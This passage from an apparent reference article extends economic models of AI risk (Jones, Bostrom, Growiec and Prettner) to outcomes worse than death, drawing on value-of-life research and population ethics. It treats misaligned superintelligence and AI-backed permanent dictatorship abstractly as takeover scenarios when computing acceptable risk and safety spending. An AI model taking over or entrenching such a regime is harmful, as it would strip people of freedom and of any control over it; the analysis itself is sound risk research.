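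Hardly anyone believes this, and the behaviour of poor people contradicts it. Jones points out that people with little consumption would be more willing to gamble their lives for higher living standards, which is plausible up to a point. But with γ = 2, the life of someone who lives on $5,700 a year has a utility of zero, so they should accept a 99% chance of dying for a 1% chance of living like the average American, because the gamble has an expected utility of 0.06. Murphy and Topel credit Rosen with drawing attention to how such a threshold affects risk-taking.

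It would be odd to trust people's choices about death at $40,000 a year and ignore them at $2,000. People may cling to life out of instinct, even when it isn't worth living, but that would also cast doubt on the choices of Americans who pay extra for a safer car, and the 6 comes from payments of that kind.

There is also direct evidence that the curve is too steep. *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion* (Kaplow, 2005) shows that a high γ implies an equally high income elasticity, so the value of a statistical life rises steeply with income. In Jones's notation, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) in dollars, and this value rises by about γ + 1/v(c) percent when consumption rises by 1%. For the average American with γ = 2, that is about 2.2%. *The value of a statistical life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) reviews more than 60 studies from ten countries and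 finds that the value rises by only 0.5% to 0.6% when income rises by 1%.

If an average American's consumption halves, the formula with γ = 2 cuts the dollar value of a year of their life by 79%, while Viscusi and Aldy's estimate implies a cut of about a third. If the elasticity stayed near 0.55, the value of life would never fall to zero, however poor someone became. Data from ten countries can't establish that the elasticity stays there for the world's poorest people, and Jones and Klenow call the evidence from developing countries "admittedly scant". But the existing evidence doesn't support a threshold at $5,700.

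Choosing a lower γ doesn't solve the problem. Kaplow finds even a γ below 1 difficult to reconcile with the estimates. With v(1) = 6, an elasticity of 0.55 requires a γ of about 0.4, and life is then better than death even with no consumption. But for any γ of 1 or less, Jones finds that infinite consumption would justify every risk of extinction short of certainty, which he calls "unappealing". The same γ has to describe utility at both low and high consumption, and no single value seems to work for both. The value that explains poor people's choices gives a reckless answer about AI, while the values that give cautious answers about AI imply that poor people should want to die.

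### How economists have repaired the function

Much of the research on the value of life concerns rich people, for whom the bottom of the curve hardly matters. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) argue that health takes up a growing share of spending as incomes rise because extra consumption quickly loses its value while an extra year of life does not, so richer people spend more on living longer. They project that the best share of spending to devote to health will probably exceed 30% by mid-century. Jones's work on AI uses the same contrast between consumption and years of life.

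Murphy and Topel set the utility of death at zero and assume a subsistence level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Consumption in their model includes the value of free time as well as purchases. They know of "no formal evidence" on how much consumption people would give up before preferring death, but they think comparisons across countries and over time suggest that the subsistence level is quite low. They set it at 10% of a 50-year-old's consumption. This choice greatly affects the value of a year of life even for people far above subsistence. For a 50-year-old man earning $60,000, a year is worth $373,000 with subsistence at 10%, $535,000 at 5% and $237,000 at 20%.

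Jones and Klenow had to consider utility at very low levels of consumption because they compare whole countries, including poor ones. They ask what share of American consumption would make living as a random person in the United States as good as living as a random person in another country. The answer depends on consumption, free time, inequality and length of life. They multiply the years lost to early death by the flow utility of a year. If flow utility in Malawi were negative, the country's life expectancy of 50 would count in its favour, because people would live through fewer years of misery.

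With log utility, average flow utility is positive at every age in every country in Jones and Klenow's main sample. With a γ of 1.5 or 2, lifetime utility would be negative in some countries. They therefore add a constant to everyone's consumption before calculating utility. The constant is 5% of average American consumption when γ is 1.5 and 20% when γ is 2. They say they add it to stop their imaginary person from preferring death to life in countries like Malawi, and that they chose round numbers large enough to do so.

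Applying the larger constant to Jones's model of AI, and leaving free time aside, makes flow utility ū − 1/(c + 0.2) when γ = 2. Setting v(1) to 6 gives ū = 5, so utility at zero consumption is 5 − 1/0.2 = 0. Starvation is now exactly as bad as death, and no level of consumption is worse than death, although the evidence about Americans is the same as before. The average American has five-sixths of the maximum possible welfare instead of six-sevenths. The data therefore leave much freedom in choosing utility below $40,000, and that choice hardly affects how the planner values a richer future.

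In the online *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* (2016), Jones and Klenow say that some of their parameter values still gave negative flow utility to some people in the poorest countries, and that this "may understate welfare" there. They treat it as a possible error that better data could correct. The appendix cites an estimate by Kremer and colleagues that rural Kenyans put a positive value on preventing a child's death, between $769 and $3,006, though this is low by American standards. Kremer and colleagues inferred this value from what the Kenyans would give up for clean water.

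The sign also matters outside comparisons of countries. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2024) measures how much population growth has added to total welfare by multiplying that growth by a value-of-life factor, which averages nearly 3 across countries since 1960. If the factor were negative, the calculation would count every additional person as a loss.

A more thorough fix would stop using one parameter, γ, to control how much people dislike risky consumption, how unwilling they are to shift consumption between years, and how quickly the value of life falls with income. Cordoba and Ripoll (2017), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, use Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, a family of utility functions that doesn't simply add up utility across years and states of the world. They report that people in such a model can be very unwilling to shift consumption over time "without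 generating implausible predictions regarding the value of life".

A model can also keep preferences homothetic, which means that multiplying all consumption by the same factor leaves the ranking of choices unchanged. If that also holds for choices between life and death, a year of life is worth the same number of years of consumption to a farmer in Malawi as to an American. Poverty could then never make life worse than death. This is probably closer to how people behave than a threshold of $5,700, but like Jones and Klenow's constant, it fixes the problem by removing the negative part of the scale. That is sensible when only consumption can make life bad, but a model of AI catastrophe has to consider other causes.

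### Why the worst lives are the poorest ones

If utility depends only on consumption, two people who consume the same amount are equally well off, even if one is a prisoner. Suppose an AI-backed dictatorship triples everyone's consumption and takes away all their freedoms. With γ = 2, flow utility rises from 6 to 6.7, so the dictatorship counts as an improvement in the model. Flow utility is negative only for people living on a few dollars a day, so negative values don't apply to these futures, which have extremely productive economies. The model fits suffering artificial minds even less well, since they may not consume anything an economist would count as consumption.

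Jones and Klenow warn that their measure leaves out political freedom and public safety, and captures health only through life expectancy. These omissions may be tolerable when comparing France with the United States, but they matter much more for a permanent tyranny, because the measure leaves out most of what makes such an outcome bad.

Adding free time to the utility function changes which lives come out worst. In Jones and Klenow's function, the disutility of work rises with the square of the hours worked. They calibrate it on Americans who work about 2,000 hours a year. Extended far beyond that, it gives a negative flow utility to someone with average American consumption who works more than about 4,900 hours a year, or 13.4 hours every day. A well-fed slave can therefore be worse off than dead in this model. The exact threshold deserves no more trust than the $5,700, since it also comes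 from extrapolating far past the data, but the function does account for overwork, which oppressed people can be forced into.

The way a new variable enters the formula also matters. Murphy and Topel multiply the utility of consumption and free time by a health index, which is 1 for perfect health and lower for illness. A positive utility multiplied by a positive fraction stays positive, so pain can bring the value of a life closer to that of death but never below it, unless the index goes negative. Below the subsistence level, where utility is negative, a lower index brings utility closer to zero, so poor health makes a miserable life look better.

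Murphy and Topel chose multiplication partly because it fits the evidence. They quote the EPA's Science Advisory Board, which reported in 2000 that no published study showed people with physical limitations or chronic illnesses paying less than healthy people to live longer. Such people seem to adjust to their condition, which is a good reason not to assume that a life is worse than death because it looks terrible from outside. But the board's evidence didn't cover how far people can adjust to torture or lifelong captivity.

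Murphy and Topel point out that a year with negative utility doesn't make someone better off dead, because better years may follow. A prisoner with ten years left to serve can have good reason to want to survive them. Jones and Klenow make the same point about periods of extreme poverty. But if an AI makes a regime permanent, no better years follow, and flow utility that stays below zero adds up to a life worse than death.

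One way to represent such a regime is to subtract the harm from utility instead of multiplying by an index. With γ = 2, flow utility becomes 7 − 1/c − s, where s is the yearly harm from oppression. Consumption can never contribute more than 7, so if s is above 7, life under the regime is worse than death no matter how rich people are. With log utility, enough wealth could always compensate. A harm of 10, for example, would be cancelled out if consumption rose 55-fold.

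## Is a person's death the same zero as humanity's extinction?

If an AI-backed regime harms people badly enough, they would be better off dead. The regime could still be better than human extinction, because it might torment some people while most live well. Conversely, a future could be worse than extinction even though nobody in it wants to die, if creating people with mediocre lives makes the world worse. These cases are easy to overlook because Jones uses zero for three things: the utility at which a living person would be equally well off dead, the utility at which adding a person doesn't change the value of the world, and the value of a future without people.

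### Death, new lives and an empty future

Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares worlds with different numbers of people. In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) call a life neutral if it is as good for the person living it as a life without experiences. By convention, a neutral life has a lifetime utility of zero. The critical level is the lifetime utility at which adding a person, without affecting anyone else, leaves the world as good as before. In *Weighing Lives*, Broome (2004) calls this the neutral level, although a life at that level doesn't have to be neutral for the person living it.

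Modelers must also choose a value for an empty world. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, note that a theory can rank a history in which no one ever lives only if someone specifies a critical level for that history too. Extinction is slightly different because people have already lived. In theories that simply add up lives, the past contributes the same amount whatever happens next, so it cancels out when comparing futures, and a future without people can be set at zero.

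Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, and so does Jones's planner, with discounting. In both, a person who has died, a person who was never born and a year with no people all contribute zero.

This makes new people and extra years of life interchangeable. In Jones's example, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%, so doubling the number of births would justify the same risk. But someone who would take a large risk to live another century might not take any risk so that more strangers could be born.

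The value of a statistical life can't settle this question, because it measures what living people give up to avoid dying. Applying it to people who don't exist yet is an ethical assumption, and that assumption matters more at lower discount rates. In Jones's baseline with γ = 2 and no AI, if births and deaths balance, people already alive account for about two-thirds of the welfare that extinction would destroy. Their share falls to about a third at his lower discount rate, and is close to zero without discounting. Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, gives tens of trillions as a very conservative estimate of the number of people whose existence extinction could prevent.

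### When good lives count against the world

Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts the critical level α from each person's lifetime utility before adding up:

value = (u₁ − α) + (u₂ − α) + … + (uₙ − α)

If α is zero, this is total utilitarianism. The main reason to choose a positive α is to avoid the philosopher Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion. Under total utilitarianism, for any population with excellent lives, there is a better one in which far more people have lives barely worth living. With a positive α, adding lives that are barely worth living lowers the total.

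Blackorby and colleagues show with an example that this doesn't imply that anyone should be killed. They set α = 2 and consider two people with lifetime utilities of 4 and 1, so the value of their world is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If killing the second person would reduce their lifetime utility to 0, that person would be worse off and the world's value would fall to 0. The world's value would have been higher, at 2, if the second person had never been born.

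Now suppose that AI determines how the next million people will live, and that extinction means none of them is born. The table leaves out everyone else and again uses a critical level of 2.

| Future | Total welfare | Critical-level value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone at 10 | 10 million | 8 million |
| Everyone at 1 | 1 million | −1 million |
| 900,000 at 10 and 100,000 at −20 | 7 million | 5 million |
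| 900,000 at 3 and 100,000 at −20 | 0.7 million | −1.3 million |
| Everyone at −5 | −5 million | −7 million |

If everyone is at 1, every life is worth living, but the future ranks below extinction on the critical-level view. The future with 900,000 people at 10 ranks far above extinction on both views, although the other 100,000 people have lives worse than no life. If 90% of people are at 10, the other 10% could be at −89 each and total welfare would still be positive. With a critical level of 2, they could be at −69 each and the future would still rank above extinction. So the existence of lives worse than death doesn't by itself make a future worse than extinction.

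The choice of critical level could greatly affect how we value a future with digital minds. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) considers a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson in which copies of human minds do most of the work in the economy. Many of them exist for only minutes or hours, to complete a single task. Even if these lives are pleasant, the total welfare in each is probably below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. A critical-level utilitarian could therefore prefer extinction to a future with trillions of such lives, which a total utilitarian might welcome.

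A positive critical level can also make the planner less cautious. In Jones's example of doubling lifespans, flow utility is 6 and people live 100 years, so lifetime utility is 600. With a critical level of 200, each life today adds 400 and a life twice as long adds 1,000. The acceptable extinction risk rises from 50% to 60%, because extinction destroys less value relative to what longer lives would add. With a critical level of 700, each life today subtracts 100. The planner would prefer extinction to continuing as we are, and would accept any risk for the longer lives.

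This view also has troubling implications. With a critical level of 30, one person with a terrible life at −30 is better than four people with decent lives at 10, since the values are −60 and −80. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues prove that no theory can avoid both it and the repugnant conclusion while meeting several other conditions they find attractive, including that the critical level is never negative and that a decision doesn't depend on the welfare of people it doesn't affect. They accept the sadistic conclusion and defend a positive critical level, but someone who finds the repugnant conclusion more acceptable can reasonably keep α at zero.

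### Other ways to rank extinction

Under total utilitarianism, enough happiness can compensate for any amount of suffering. Prioritarianism gives more weight to the welfare of people who are worse off. If every unit of welfare below zero counts five times, the future with 900,000 people at 10 and 100,000 at −20 is worth 9 million minus 10 million, which puts it below extinction. Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so even a future with everyone at 10 is worse than a world without anyone who can suffer, if those lives contain some pain. Mogensen points out that human extinction alone might not produce such a world, because animals would still be around.

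Person-affecting views start from the common instinct, described by Broome (2005), that a new person may be good or bad for others, but the goodness of that person's own life doesn't count for or against creating them. Many people still think it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable. This combination, known as the procreation asymmetry, seems to favour extinction. If good lives count for nothing, the 100,000 people at −20 give that future a total of −2 million.

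Mogensen argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. The example starts with a world whose only inhabitant, Afryea, has a welfare of 5. Adding two people with a welfare of 1 each should be neutral, so the world with Afryea alone is not better than the world with all three. If one of the added people instead had a welfare of −1 and the other had 5, that would seem to be an improvement, since one loses 2 and the other gains 4. The world with Afryea alone is therefore not better than this last world either, even though one of the added lives is not worth living. This means good lives can cancel out bad ones without adding any value of their own.

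They can also cancel out good things in the same way, which is a problem for anyone who wants to defend humanity's survival on this basis. Survival may then be neither better than extinction, nor worse, nor equally good. In that case, no single number can represent extinction, and Jones's cutoff can't be calculated. Bostrom's timing model avoids the problem by considering only people who are alive now. They would exist whatever happens, so he only has to compare their lives with their deaths.

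Broome says in *Counting the cost of global warming* that total and average utilitarianism differ most about extinction. Average utilitarianism judges a history by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. New people improve that average if their welfare is above the average of everyone else, so whether extinction is better than a given future depends on how well past people lived. If past people averaged 4, a future with everyone at 1 would be worse than extinction. But if they averaged −6, a future with everyone at −5 would be better than extinction, even though every life in it would be worse than no life.

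The average welfare of past lives could be negative if animals count. Mogensen notes that wild animals make up the vast majority of past lives on Earth, and many of them starve, fall ill or get eaten while young. Whether their lives are bad on balance is disputed. Most population ethicists find it extremely implausible that adding miserable people could improve the world. But when Mogensen and colleagues showed people concrete examples of populations, participants tended to judge that adding miserable people was good if it raised the average.

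Extinction could also destroy something besides welfare. Mogensen discusses the view that humanity is valuable in itself and worth preserving, like a great painting. If losing humanity is as bad as losing 2 million units of welfare, on top of any lost welfare, then a million people with a welfare of −1 each would still be better than extinction. Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves to be valued in this way, given what it has done to people and to other species.

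### A tenth of the people, or a tenth of the chance

A planner who adds up welfare is indifferent between losing 10% of the population for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing everyone. Jones explains that each person faces a 10% chance of dying in both cases. He adds that many people feel the two risks should be treated differently, which could lower the cutoffs.

The indifference between losing 10% of people and a 10% chance of extinction depends on an assumption about births. In Jones's model, the population grows at a fixed rate, so if 10% of people die, every later generation is also 10% smaller. Suppose instead that humanity would last for 1,000 equally large generations and that the population recovers two generations after a disaster. A disaster that kills 10% of people would then remove 0.02% of all future lives, while a 10% chance of extinction would remove 10% on average,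 or 500 times as many.

Parfit assumed that the population would recover when he argued that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is greater than the difference between no one and 99% dying. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, show that recovery isn't guaranteed. In a Malthusian model, where scarce natural resources limit the population, the survivors of a disaster have more resources each, so their numbers grow back. But in standard models of modern family decisions, a disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion leaves the population permanently smaller. Jones's equal treatment of the two risks is therefore defensible even for someone who cares about future generations, but only if the population doesn't recover.

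In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) separate the two risks by how much each should make people discount the future. If m is the yearly risk of individual death and M is the yearly risk of extinction, a completely selfish person values utility next year at (1 − M) × (1 − m) times utility this year, so it makes no difference to them which risk is higher. A family that cares equally about its descendants and stays the same size multiplies next year's utility only by 1 − M, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

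Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognize a higher extinction risk become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. With constant population and utility, the future in their model is worth 1/M years of present welfare, which is 100 years if M is 1% and 50 years if it is 2%. Permanently lowering M by 0.1 percentage points adds about 11 years if M starts at 1%, but fewer than 3 if it starts at 2%. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk. This exception is large because nobody would pay for prevention they expected to fail. A measure that cut M from 2% to 0.1% would add 950 years.

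Extinction risk works like impatience in this model only because the years after extinction have a utility of zero. If people survive a catastrophe in permanent misery, their years still count, and a higher discount rate would make the planner care less about those years.

### Which extinction is worth zero?

Some researchers explicitly set extinction at zero. Alexandrie and Eden normalize the value of near-term extinction to 0 and the value of a future without catastrophe to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use near-term extinction to define quantities of value. They count the best achievable future as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than the other future for certain.

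One objection is that extinction can happen in very different ways. A slow, painful end would be worse than zero because of the suffering before it, while a peaceful decline over a million years of happy lives would be far better than zero. An exact zero therefore requires a specific event, such as everyone painlessly ceasing to exist tomorrow. Jones's catastrophe is immediate, so only the manner of death is unspecified, and a few terrible weeks would hardly matter compared with the loss of all later years.

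An AI that kills everyone might leave behind machines that can suffer or flourish. Mogensen notes that digital minds might make the future extremely good or extremely bad, because they would be easy to copy and might have experiences unlike those of any animal. If such minds outlive us and their welfare counts, a world without humans could be worth much more or much less than zero.

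## How much AI risk is acceptable once welfare can fall below death?

Jones's planner makes a single decision about whether to adopt AI, and adoption leads to either prosperity or extinction. A worse-than-death outcome adds a third possibility. Extinction has probability e and still has a value of zero. The worse-than-death outcome has probability h and a value of −H, so H measures how far it lies below extinction. If neither happens, AI goes well and total expected welfare is V1. Without AI, welfare is V0, assuming for now that nothing worse than death can happen in that case.

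Jones doesn't include such an outcome, and neither do the extensions of his models discussed below, so the calculations with h and H are this reference's own illustrations. They use the published models' numbers where possible, but the values of H are only examples.

### Adding a third outcome to the single gamble

The planner should adopt AI if

(1 − e − h) × V1 − h × H ≥ V0

Dividing by V1 and using the extinction cutoff, δ* = 1 − V0/V1, gives the highest extinction risk the planner should accept:

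e ≤ δ* − h × (1 + H/V1)

If h is zero, this is Jones's original rule. Otherwise, each percentage point of h lowers the acceptable risk of extinction by 1 + H/V1 percentage points. The 1 accounts for the good future people lose, as they would in extinction, and H/V1 accounts for the misery they get instead. If H equals V1, a 1% chance of the worse-than-death outcome counts as much as a 2% chance of extinction. If H is ten times V1, it counts as much as an 11% chance.

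With γ = 2 and 10% growth, Jones's cutoff is 4.9%. Even if AI carries no risk of extinction, the highest acceptable h is 4.9% divided by 1 + H/V1. The table also shows the rule applied to Jones's cutoffs for almost-log utility and for an AI that halves mortality.

| Case (10% growth) | Extinction cutoff | Highest h if H = V1 | If H = 10V1 | If H = 100V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 2.45% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
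| γ = 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 17.5% | 3.2% | 0.35% |
| γ = 2, half the mortality | 29% | 14.5% | 2.6% | 0.29% |

These values of H may be easier to judge as welfare per year. In the first row, V1 is 341.7. At Jones's total discount rate of 2%, H = V1 corresponds to a permanent flow utility of −6.8 a year, H = 10V1 to −68, and H = 100V1 to −683. The average American has a flow utility of 6 today.

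The same misery is a smaller multiple of V1 when the good future is better. With almost-log utility, V1 is 538, so at a flow utility of −68, H is only about 6.3 times V1, and the highest acceptable h is 4.8% instead of 3.2%. If AI also made consumption infinite, V1 would be 5,300, and the planner would accept a 57% chance of that misery. With γ = 2, infinite consumption would hardly change the highest acceptable h, because it barely raises V1. So even when the model includes an outcome worse than death, a planner with almost-log utility isn't cautious about a sufficiently rich future.

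In practice, a planner would probably face both risks. Suppose h is a tenth of e and H is 10V1. Each point of extinction risk then comes with a tenth of a point of h, and the two together count as much as 2.1 points of extinction risk alone. With the 4.9% cutoff, the planner should accept an extinction risk of at most 2.3% and an h of 0.23%.

A planner who is unsure about H should use its average. If H is equally likely to be V1 or 100V1, the average is 50.5V1 and the highest acceptable h is just under 0.1%. This is about a fifth of the limit for H = 10V1, which many people might regard as a reasonable middle value. The worst possibilities can therefore largely determine the highest acceptable h even if they aren't especially likely.

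The rule also works for a future that is disappointing but better than extinction. If people permanently lose control but keep half the welfare of V1, each point of probability uses up half a point of tolerance. In Growiec and Prettner's model, where disempowerment is worth zero, each point uses up one. That is twice the correct amount for the half-as-good future, and an eleventh of the correct amount for a future worse than death with H equal to 10V1.

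The date of the catastrophe also matters, at least to a planner who discounts the future. Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate doom, but accepts about a 1.2% chance of doom 50 years after the AI takes over, along with a tiny risk of immediate doom. Nearly all of the difference comes from discounting. At 3% a year, welfare 50 years from now counts for only 22% as much as welfare today. If doom instead meant misery as far below extinction as the good future is above it, both limits would halve, to 0.14% and about 0.6%. The planner would still accept a higher risk of later misery, even though the people living through it would suffer just as much.

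### Choosing how long to run AI

In Jones's other model, the planner chooses the number of years, T, to run AI. Let δ now be the yearly probability of extinction and η (eta) the yearly probability of falling permanently into a state with a flow utility of −k. Without the population and discounting terms, expected welfare is

exp(−(δ + η)T) × u(c) − k × η/(δ + η) × [1 − exp(−(δ + η)T)]

Here exp is the exponential function, since e now stands for a probability. The first term is the chance of avoiding both catastrophes times the utility of the people who do. The second term is the chance of a catastrophe, times the share of catastrophes that lead to misery, times how bad that misery is.

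Another year of AI raises the survivors' utility by g × u′(c) × c. It also costs (δ + η) × u(c) in lost good futures and η × k in misery. The planner stops when the gain equals the cost. Dividing both by u′(c) × c gives

g = (δ + η) × v(c) + η × k / (u′(c) × c)

Without the last term, this is Jones's condition that the value of a year of life should equal growth divided by risk. The last term measures misery in years of consumption, just as v(c) measures the value of a year of life. At today's average American consumption, u′(c) × c is 1 for every γ, so k is already in years of consumption.

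If k is 6, a year in the bad state is as far below death as a year of average American life is above it. Avoiding that year would be worth six years of consumption, or about $240,000 at Jones's figure of $40,000 a year. If k is 40, avoiding it would be worth $1.6 million. These amounts measure welfare, not what anyone could pay.

Suppose AI produces 10% growth and the total risk is 1% a year, as in Jones's main example, but a tenth of catastrophes lead to the bad state. Then δ is 0.9% and η is 0.1%. The table shows how many years the planner should run the AI.

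| k, in years of today's consumption | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 34 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 40, it is best not to start the AI, whatever γ is. On the first day, another year of AI would raise consumption by 10%. The 1% risk of losing a good life worth six years of consumption costs 6% of a year's consumption, leaving a gain of 4%. A 0.1% risk of a state with k = 40 exactly cancels that gain. γ affects only how these values change as people get richer, so it makes no difference on the first day. A planner with log utility who would otherwise run the AI for 40 years, and accept a 33% chance of extinction, should therefore leave it off.

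The planner's decision to start depends on η × k, so a rarer but proportionally worse state has the same effect. The planner refuses to start once k reaches 400 if a hundredth of catastrophes lead to the bad state, or once it reaches 8 if half of them do.

Jones assumes that consumption stops growing once the planner switches the AI off. Bostrom cites an extension that allows 2% growth without AI and lets the risk arrive over time. With almost-log utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. Switching the AI off sacrifices less consumption when the economy keeps growing without it.

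The same extension considers a six-month pause that would cut the yearly risk by 5% or 10% of its original level. With 30% growth under AI, the pause could raise the discounted value of the future by up to about 3.3%, but in some cases it lowered that value by around 0.4% because people waited longer for the benefits. Extinction is again the only catastrophe considered. If the risk included outcomes worse than death, reducing it would be worth more and the loss from waiting would be no greater, so a pause would be easier to justify.

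### Longer lives and larger populations

In Bostrom's simplest model, a successful launch of superintelligence gives people 1,400 more years to live instead of 40, which justifies an extinction risk of up to 97%. Suppose the launch can't kill anyone but has a probability h of putting everyone in a miserable state for 1,400 years. Let b be how bad a year in that state is compared with how good a year is after a successful launch. If good years after the launch are as good as years today, launching is better when

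(1 − h) × 1,400 − h × b × 1,400 > 40

so h has to be below 97%/(1 + b). If the bad outcome is as bad as the good one is good, b is 1 and the threshold falls to about 49%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%.

Longer lives were the main reason for accepting so much risk, but the same medicine could prolong the bad outcome. If people in the miserable state lived only the 40 years they have left today, the thresholds would be 94% for b = 1 and 76% for b = 10. Most of the reduction in the thresholds therefore comes from the length of the misery. For the misery to last longer, whoever is in control would have to keep treating people and prevent them from escaping through death. An AI or a regime that was indifferent to people might do neither.

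Discounting makes the length of a bad outcome matter less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's extinction threshold is 44%. With a bad outcome that lasts 1,400 years, the threshold falls to 22% if b is 1 and 4% if b is 10. With one that lasts 40 years, it falls to 28% if b is 1 and about 7% if b is 10.

Bostrom adds that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence, plausibly 100%, because it is far from certain that such an AI would kill everyone. This is true only if survivors have reasonably good lives. Suppose a misaligned AI kills everyone half the time. If it otherwise leaves people with 1,400 good years, launching is better even if misalignment is certain. But if it leaves them with 1,400 bad years, the highest acceptable probability of misalignment is about 65% for b = 1 and 16% for b = 10. The possibility of survival can therefore make misalignment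 either more or less acceptable than it would be if extinction were certain.

A worse-than-death outcome can also greatly change the best time to launch. In Bostrom's timing model, if the starting risk is 20% and safety research reduces it by 10% a year, the best delay is about 8 months without discounting. If a tenth of catastrophes put people in the 1,400-year state with b = 10, the average catastrophe is twice as bad as extinction. This has the same effect on the best delay as doubling the starting risk. Safety research takes 6.6 years to halve the risk, so the best delay rises by 6.6 years, to a little over 7 years.

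The calculation assumes that safety research reduces both kinds of catastrophe equally quickly. Research might not do this if the main danger is a small group using a well-behaved AI to rule everyone else, since making AI more obedient doesn't prevent that. Waiting would then be less useful than the calculation implies.

Population growth raises the same issue as longer lives. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable extinction risk is then 52%, compared with 30% in the version closest to Jones's. harsimony considers accepting that much risk too reckless, especially for a society that has to take such gambles repeatedly, and tries giving each additional person less weight than the last. Using the logarithm of population lowers the acceptable risk to 36%, and a more risk-averse function lowers it to 8%.

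All of these versions set death at zero and include no worse outcome. If the larger population would also live through a bad outcome, H grows with V1. With H = 10V1, the 52% cutoff corresponds to a maximum h of 4.7%, and the 8% cutoff to a maximum of about 0.7%. If the additional people would exist only in the good future, H would be a smaller multiple of V1, and the planner could accept a larger h.

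### Spending to reduce the risk

So far, the planner has decided whether or when to use AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a statistical life is valued at the usual $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person of roughly $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He doesn't assume that 4% was the right amount, and an earlier model he built with two other economists suggested that avoiding the pandemic's deaths would have been worth far more.

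The value of removing a risk isn't the same as the best amount to spend on it, because spending may not work very well. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption c and safety spending x. The extinction risk δ(x) falls as x rises, and people find out after about ten years whether they survive. They choose x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where V is the value of the rest of their lives and β (beta) discounts it. The best x satisfies

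u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the welfare people lose by giving up the last dollar of consumption. The right side is how much spending that dollar on safety lowers the risk, times the value of what extinction would take away. Each further dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before.

Jones starts with a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share drops to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to 7.2% if the risk is 1% but a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable part. More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If a year's GDP would remove four-fifths of the removable part, the best share falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because people need to spend less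 to get most of the benefit.

None of these figures include any value for future generations. Giving some weight to a future population as large as the present one raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

Since nobody knows the right parameters, Jones also runs 10 million simulations, with starting risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of assumptions about how well safety spending works. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about a third, in which the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones tells Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", but the simulations depend on ranges he chose without direct evidence about how well such spending works.

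Extinction is the only catastrophe in this model. To add a worse-than-death outcome, split δ(x) into a probability of extinction, e(x), and a probability of the worse outcome, h(x). The condition for the best x becomes

u′(c) = β × [−e′(x) × V − h′(x) × (V + H)]

Reducing e by one point is worth V, but reducing h by one point is worth V + H, because it prevents the misery as well as the loss of a good future. The same holds in the single gamble, with V1 in place of V. If avoiding a point of extinction risk is worth $100,000 per person, avoiding a point of h is worth $200,000 if H equals the value of the good future, and $1.1 million if H is ten times that value.

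People can't spend $1.1 million each out of an income of $85,000, and the best budget rises much more slowly than these figures. Suppose a tenth of Jones's 1% risk is of an outcome with H = 10V, and spending reduces both kinds of risk in the same proportion. The average catastrophe is then twice as bad as extinction, and the best share of GDP rises from 15.8% to 23.2%. Jones gets the same share for a starting risk of 2%, because doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the risk. With H = 100V, the average catastrophe is 11 times as bad as extinction, but the best share is still only about 40%. The share rises slowly because giving up consumption becomes more painful as people have less of it, and because the first dollars spent remove much of the risk that spending can remove.

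The effect can be larger when the best choice in Jones's model is to spend nothing. In one of his examples, spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, so even the first dollar isn't worth spending. If the average catastrophe is twice as bad as extinction, the best amount to spend rises from zero to about 8% of GDP a year. Some spending would therefore be worthwhile in some of the simulations where doing nothing was best.

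In Growiec and Prettner's model, willingness to pay to avoid a 10% chance of extinction is about 87% of yearly consumption, which is already close to its limit. It would be about 98% if the catastrophe were as much worse than extinction as the good future is better than it. These figures are for removing the risk completely, so they aren't budgets for safety programmes that might fail.

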